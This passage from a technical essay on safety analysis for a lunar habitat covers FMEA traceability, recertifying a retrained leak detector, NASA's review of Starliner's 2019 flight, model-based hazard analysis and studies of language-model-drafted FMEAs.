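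*AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (Younus, Kabir and colleagues, 2025) attributes part of the problem to analysts writing FMEAs in ordinary language, with inconsistent terms and no link to the engineers' models. When the design changes, someone has to read the whole document to find the affected rows. Companies also often treat the FMEA as a compliance exercise, so people have little reason to update it.

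### A traceability record

Bayt requires a matrix that traces each of NASA's human-rating requirements to the responsible part of the programme and to the evidence. A record for a single hazard can also include the display and the crew procedure. The last column lists what each entry depends on.

| Link | Entry for the habitat | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | H-01: large leak while the hatch is open (catastrophic) | Module volumes and number of crew |
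| Failure modes | HD-01: the hatch drive does not close. LD-01: the detector misses a large leak. | Drive design; detector weights, version 1 |
| Hazard controls | Pressure switches at 95 and 85 kPa; hatch that the crew can shut by hand | Switch settings and wiring |
| Property | The hatch seals within 15 seconds after the controller declares a leak, unless something blocks it. | Controller logic; five-second hatch travel |
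| Tests | T-1: engineers lower the pressure while the detector reports "no leak". T-2: sleeping volunteers respond to a simulated hole. | Test chamber; alarm sounds; sleeping arrangements |
| Display | Detector's verdict beside the measured pressure | Format of the detector's output |
| Crew procedure | Gather at the hatch, count heads and shut the hatch by hand if it is still open. | A response time of 150 seconds |

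An engineer can start from the hazard and check that every control has a test. In this record the switch at 85 kPa has no test, because T-1 covers only the alarm at 95 kPa. The engineer can also start from a change and work back. If dust slows the hatch from 5 seconds to 20, the property and any calculation that assumed 15 seconds for the countdown and closure no longer hold.

The record's usefulness depends on what people think to include in its last column. Sleeping arrangements appear there because someone realised that they affect the drill. If a crew member moved a bunk next to a noisy pump, the 150 seconds might no longer be realistic, but no engineer would know about the change. The crew therefore need a short list of everyday changes they must report.

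### Replacing the leak detector

If engineers retrain the leak detector on data from the habitat's first six months and want to install version 2, the record helps them decide which work to repeat.

| Item | What to do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| FMEA rows LD-01 to LD-03 | Review them and look for new failure modes. | Version 2 may miss different leaks. |
| False-alarm rate and stated confidence | Measure both again. | The old figures describe version 1. |
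| Time from the start of a leak to its detection | Measure it again. | Version 2 may need more readings. |
| Property for sealing the hatch | Keep the proof if the detector's output has the same format and meaning. | The proof covers the controller after it has declared a leak. |
| Test T-1 | Keep the result if the switch and wiring are unchanged. | The test already assumes that the detector has missed the leak. |
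| Test T-2 and the crew procedure | Repeat the drill if the alarms come at different times or in a different order. | The crew practised with version 1. |
| FMEA row HD-01 | No change | The motor does not depend on the detector. |

The pressure switches do not use the detector, so the evidence for them remains valid with every new version of it. Without the switches, each retraining would require re-examining the whole argument that the crew can survive a missed leak.

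Before approving version 2, engineers should compare it with version 1 on each simulated leak and examine every case that got worse, because a better average score is not enough. Suppose version 1 missed ten of 1,000 simulated leaks and version 2 misses six. Version 2 could still be more dangerous if four of those six are large leaks that version 1 detected.

Engineers can check version 2's false alarm rate by replaying recorded pressure readings from normal operation. This works because the detector does not affect the readings until it raises an alarm. If version 2 gives no false alarms in a recording of length T, the 95 percent upper bound on its rate is about 3/T. Six months of recordings can therefore support a limit of one false alarm every two months, and a limit of one every six months would take 18 months. The recordings must not include training data, or the result will look better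 than it should.

Changes in timing are easy to overlook. Suppose version 1 classified one reading every second, version 2 classifies one every two seconds, and the unchanged controller still waits for six readings that look like a leak before it responds. Detection then takes about six seconds longer, during which a five-centimetre hole lowers the pressure by more than 2 kPa.

Engineers can introduce version 2 cautiously by running it beside version 1 for several weeks without letting it sound an alarm or move the hatch. They can then investigate each disagreement between the two versions. This trial would be a good test for false alarms, but it would hardly test for missed leaks.

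### When NASA reviews a certification

Human-rating certification applies to a design and a class of missions. Under HEOMD-003, NASA must repeat the certification when the system's architecture or operation changes substantially, or when building, testing or flying the system exposes a gap in the earlier certification that raises the risk enough to require new authorisation. An in-flight anomaly can expose such a gap.

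The programme manager, NASA's technical authorities and the director of the Johnson Space Center evaluate every change that affects the certification. If any of them judges that a change increases the risk to the crew or substantially affects the basis for certification, the programme must update its evidence and submit a new certification request to NASA's Associate Administrator. The new certification covers only the affected items, which makes requesting it more practical.

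Before each mission, the programme manager also has to review:

- whether the programme has followed its plan for controlling and maintaining the configuration;
- whether the mission stays within the certified limits;
- anomalies from the previous mission that affect the certification, and how engineers resolved them;
- changes to the design, manufacturing or testing that are likely to affect the risk to the crew.

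Bayt also requires a plan for keeping the system in its "as-certified" condition until disposal, and another for collecting and analysing data throughout its life. A detector that kept learning in flight would be hard to reconcile with the first plan, because its behaviour could drift from what NASA had certified without anyone approving a change. Freezing the detector's weights between approved updates avoids this drift.

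The word "substantial" leaves room for judgement. The programme should treat new model weights as a design change rather than routine maintenance, because in the habitat they can change when a hatch closes on people. Small changes can also add up. The programme has to summarise the changes since the last certification that could affect that certification, but the summary might omit ten changes that reviewers judged harmless individually. Reviewers can guard against this by occasionally comparing the current system directly with the certified one.

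### Starliner's uncrewed flight in 2019

Starliner made its first flight, without a crew, in December 2019. NASA describes three main anomalies:

- **The clock was wrong.** Starliner copied the time from its Atlas V rocket before the final countdown had begun, which is when the rocket sets the correct time. After separation, Starliner's software was working from the wrong point in the mission and did not carry out the right manoeuvres.
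- **A second software error affected separation.** The wrong clock prompted engineers to review other phases of the flight. They found an error in the sequence for separating and disposing of the service module, and corrected it in time.
- **Communication was unreliable.** Radio interference intermittently prevented controllers from sending commands.

The clock error arose at the interface between Starliner and its rocket: Starliner read the rocket's clock too early, so the error did not require the clock to fail. An FMEA of the capsule alone could easily miss this if its ground rules assumed correct inputs from the rocket. The second error shows why engineers should search for similar faults elsewhere after an anomaly. If they had corrected only the clock error, the separation sequence would still have been wrong.

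A joint NASA and Boeing team identified 61 corrective and preventive actions for the two software errors. Boeing agreed to fix the code, strengthen its reviews, test whole phases of flight on more realistic simulators, and check the software whenever the hardware design changed. NASA classified the flight as a "high visibility close call", a label it had used about 24 times since 2004.

NASA also planned to reassess how Boeing had verified every software control in the hazard reports, and to reopen reports where necessary. It included the test environments and test scripts in this review because a completed test could still miss a fault. For example, a simulator that always supplied the correct time could make the manoeuvres look well verified without testing how Starliner obtained the time.

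NASA also planned to revisit every hazard cause that involved an interface between systems, and to establish which document was the definitive source for each interface's data. Without a definitive source, two teams can each verify their software correctly against different versions of the same interface.

These were sensible responses to the software errors, but the thruster problems the flight had revealed were still unresolved when a crew flew in 2024.

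### Analyses built into system models

Updating a table by hand takes long enough that people put it off. Several groups have tried to connect the analysis to a model of the system, so that a change in the model shows which parts of the analysis need updating.

Mbaye and colleagues propose a "computational" FHA intended to help experts rather than replace them. Software first searches accident and incident reports for hazards that might apply to the new system. Analysts then describe the system's functions and interactions in a formal modelling language. Finally, they simulate single failures, combined failures and changes in the surroundings, and repeat the simulations when the design changes or new operational data arrive.

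The first part already exists as a NASA tool called MIKA, which researchers have applied to reports from the National Transportation Safety Board and NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. But people submit some of these reports voluntarily, so a hazard's absence from them is weak evidence that it doesn't occur. Simulations take considerable effort to set up and still reflect the analyst's assumptions. Mbaye and colleagues also acknowledge that their early attempts did not integrate the parts well enough for data to update the models repeatedly. They wrote their proposal for aviation, and a lunar habitat would have far fewer past incidents to draw on.

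NASA's Stennis Space Center has put FMEA logic inside a digital twin, a software model of the equipment and its connections that receives live telemetry during operations (Figueroa, 2023, *Autonomy Technologies for Systems of a Moon Base*). One FMEA row covers a leak from any sealed part of a fluid system. The software identifies which parts are currently sealed, then checks their sensors for falling pressure. Engineers write the rule once, and it applies to each sealed section in the model.

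The same software can generate a tree of causes for a particular fault. In Figueroa's example, a power switch fails open and the current drops. The software follows the connections from the switch to the equipment it supplies, then to the subsystem that needs the equipment. If that subsystem is critical and the spacecraft is climbing to orbit, the result is an abort.

This would suit the habitat because the modules are separate sealed spaces when the hatch is closed and a single volume when it is open. The model would also need to include the position of the equalising valve. Otherwise, the software would treat module A as sealed while air flowed into module B, and would repeat the false alarm that the STPA found. Figueroa gives no accuracy figures, so the examples show how the approach works but not how often it identifies the right cause.

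Software can also derive a functional FMEA from a model of a system's functions. Pantoji (2025), in *MBSE-driven early Risk Management*, tried this on NEBULA-Xplorer, a planned X-ray astronomy satellite. Pantoji converted its functions into a graph, with functions as points and the exchanges between them as arrows. Software checked the design against rules, such as one requiring enough power, and traced how losing one function could affect its neighbours. The results supplied the fields of a functional FMEA, including a severity based on the ECSS classes.

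The thesis demonstrates the method on one satellite early in its design, so it cannot show whether the FMEA would have predicted later failures. A graph also contains only the links someone has drawn. In the habitat, an engineer might draw the command from the controller to the hatch but forget that air connects the valve to the pressure sensors.

Younus and colleagues see a role for ontologies, formal vocabularies that define kinds of things and the relations between them. An ontology could establish that "hatch drive" in one document and "door motor" in another are the same item, so that both documents are updated when the item changes. It could also give a machine-learning tool a structure that people can check. According to their review, the main obstacles are data quality, explainability, a lack of common standards and adoption across engineering disciplines. Consistent names alone would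 help with change control, even in a project without AI.

### FMEAs drafted by language models

A language model can fill in an FMEA table in minutes, which could make frequent updates practical. The measured results depend heavily on the information the model is given.

In *From Documents to Database*, Kabakci-Zorlu, Lorenzi and colleagues (2025) asked a small IBM model to list the places where 12 types of equipment could fail. They then compared its lists with an expert FMEA database, measuring precision (the share of the model's answers that were correct) and recall (the share of the experts' answers that the model found).

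| Text given to the model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Three extracts from a guide | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Five extracts from a guide | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| The whole guide | 0.99 | 0.84 |

The strong result in the last row came from guides that the researchers had written for the test and that contained the correct answers. The experiment therefore measures how well the model extracts failure locations from a document, not how well it discovers them. Even with the whole guide, the model missed about three of the 21 locations on a typical list. A new habitat would not yet have a guide containing the answers.

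*An Intelligent Fault Diagnosis Method* describes a test on aircraft engines in which a language model's reports covered 34 percent of the relevant causal chains without FMEA knowledge and 71 percent with it. An outdated FMEA could therefore mislead an assistant that relies on it.

Ranking hazards appears to be harder than describing them. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 hazard analyses from the car industry and set aside 1,000 to test nine language models. All the analyses concern a car that produces drive force or torque when it should not. The models were almost perfect at naming the people at risk, but their accounts of how the hazard would develop matched the experts' much less well, with a best score of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

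The models also rated severity, exposure and how easily a driver could control the car, which together determine the required safety level. The best score for the safety level was 0.261 out of 1, on a measure that weights rare and common levels equally. The models were particularly weak at judging drivers' ability to control the car. The habitat's FHA depends on the same kind of judgement wherever it assumes that the crew will respond correctly.

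The most dangerous error was to decide that a hazard needed no special safety level when the experts had assigned one. The models made this error in 14.9 percent of such cases when they answered directly, and in 41.0 percent when they were asked to write out their reasoning first. A reviewer might well find the answers with written reasoning more convincing. The test covered one type of malfunction, and newer models may do better than those it used, such as GPT-5.5. Even so, an engineer should not let a model lower a severity class without independent review.

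Language models seem more useful for suggesting rows that people have missed. In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, medical physicists and software developers used several models to look for new failure modes in a radiotherapy planning tool that earlier studies had analysed. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) bases each suggested scenario on NASA's aviation incident reports, so an expert can check its source. A wrong suggestion wastes some reviewing time, but a row missing from a table that only a model has drafted could do much more harm.

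The drafting tool also needs a safety analysis. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, applied STPA to their own STPA software. The hazards they found included unlogged calls to the language model, instructions that changed between runs, and a tampered system description that steered the result. Their tool records the model version and a digital fingerprint of each prompt and answer. It also creates an entry for every type of unsafe control action, and the model must fill in each entry or mark it as inapplicable.

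That structure prevents the model from skipping a category, but the model can still fill it with a poor answer. The choice of model also mattered. When the tool analysed itself, a stronger pair of models recovered all eight principles for governing such tools, and a weaker pair recovered three.

Another risk is that the analyst and the system it analyses miss the same failures. Suppose the same language model drafts the habitat's FMEA and serves as the crew's assistant. If the model does not link a failed heater to a possible drop in pressure, it will probably leave that row out of the FMEA. Engineers will then have no reason to test the case, and when the heater fails, the assistant may wrongly report a leak to the crew. Using another company's model would help only partly, because different models may have learned from much of the same text.

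The team should write its own list of failure modes before reading the model's. It can also test the model by removing 20 rows from a reviewed FMEA and counting how many the model restores. If the model restores 12, the team has a rough idea of how much the model might miss elsewhere, though rows that experts already know about are probably easier to find than the ones they have overlooked.

### Gaps in assurance and shared records

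The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA) report *Autonomous Aerospace Systems Research and Development Priorities* (2025) lists several missing methods, including a way to design autonomous systems in modules that engineers can replace and verify while keeping the whole system safe. The leak detector is a simple case because pressure switches limit the harm it can do, but replacing a planner that affects every other system would be much harder.

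AIAA also finds gaps in predicting the combined behavior of many autonomous components, verifying learned perception, and detecting failures faster than a person could. Different layers of a system may use different descriptions of the world, each with its own assumptions. Runtime monitors also need more work, partly to keep them from restricting a system more than necessary.

Its most debatable criticism is that certification concentrates on "proving safety" instead of managing risk, and that some verification takes great effort but adds little evidence of safety. The second point is persuasive, since repeating the hatch motor's tests after every new set of detector weights would add nothing. But managing risk requires estimating it, and the habitat's engineers have no estimate for missed leaks. A rule such as one-failure tolerance still protects the crew when such estimates are missing.

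Better records would improve the estimates. *Recommendations to Advance Space Trusted Autonomy*, by Jones, Stafford and colleagues, reports on an earlier study by NASA, the Air Force and the National Reconnaissance Office, which operates US spy satellites. Its first recommendation is to document spacecraft anomalies more thoroughly, share the records, and use them to develop software that can detect, diagnose and respond to problems. It also reports barriers to gathering and sharing this information. Secrecy and commercial interests are probably among them.

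For autonomous software, a useful record would include the sensor readings, the software version, what the software inferred and did, and how people responded. If the habitat's crew cancelled a false hatch closure and recorded only "hatch reset", the next analyst would not know whether to examine the sensor, the detector or the motor. Operators should also share how many hours the system ran normally, because five false alarms in a week call for a different response than five in ten years.
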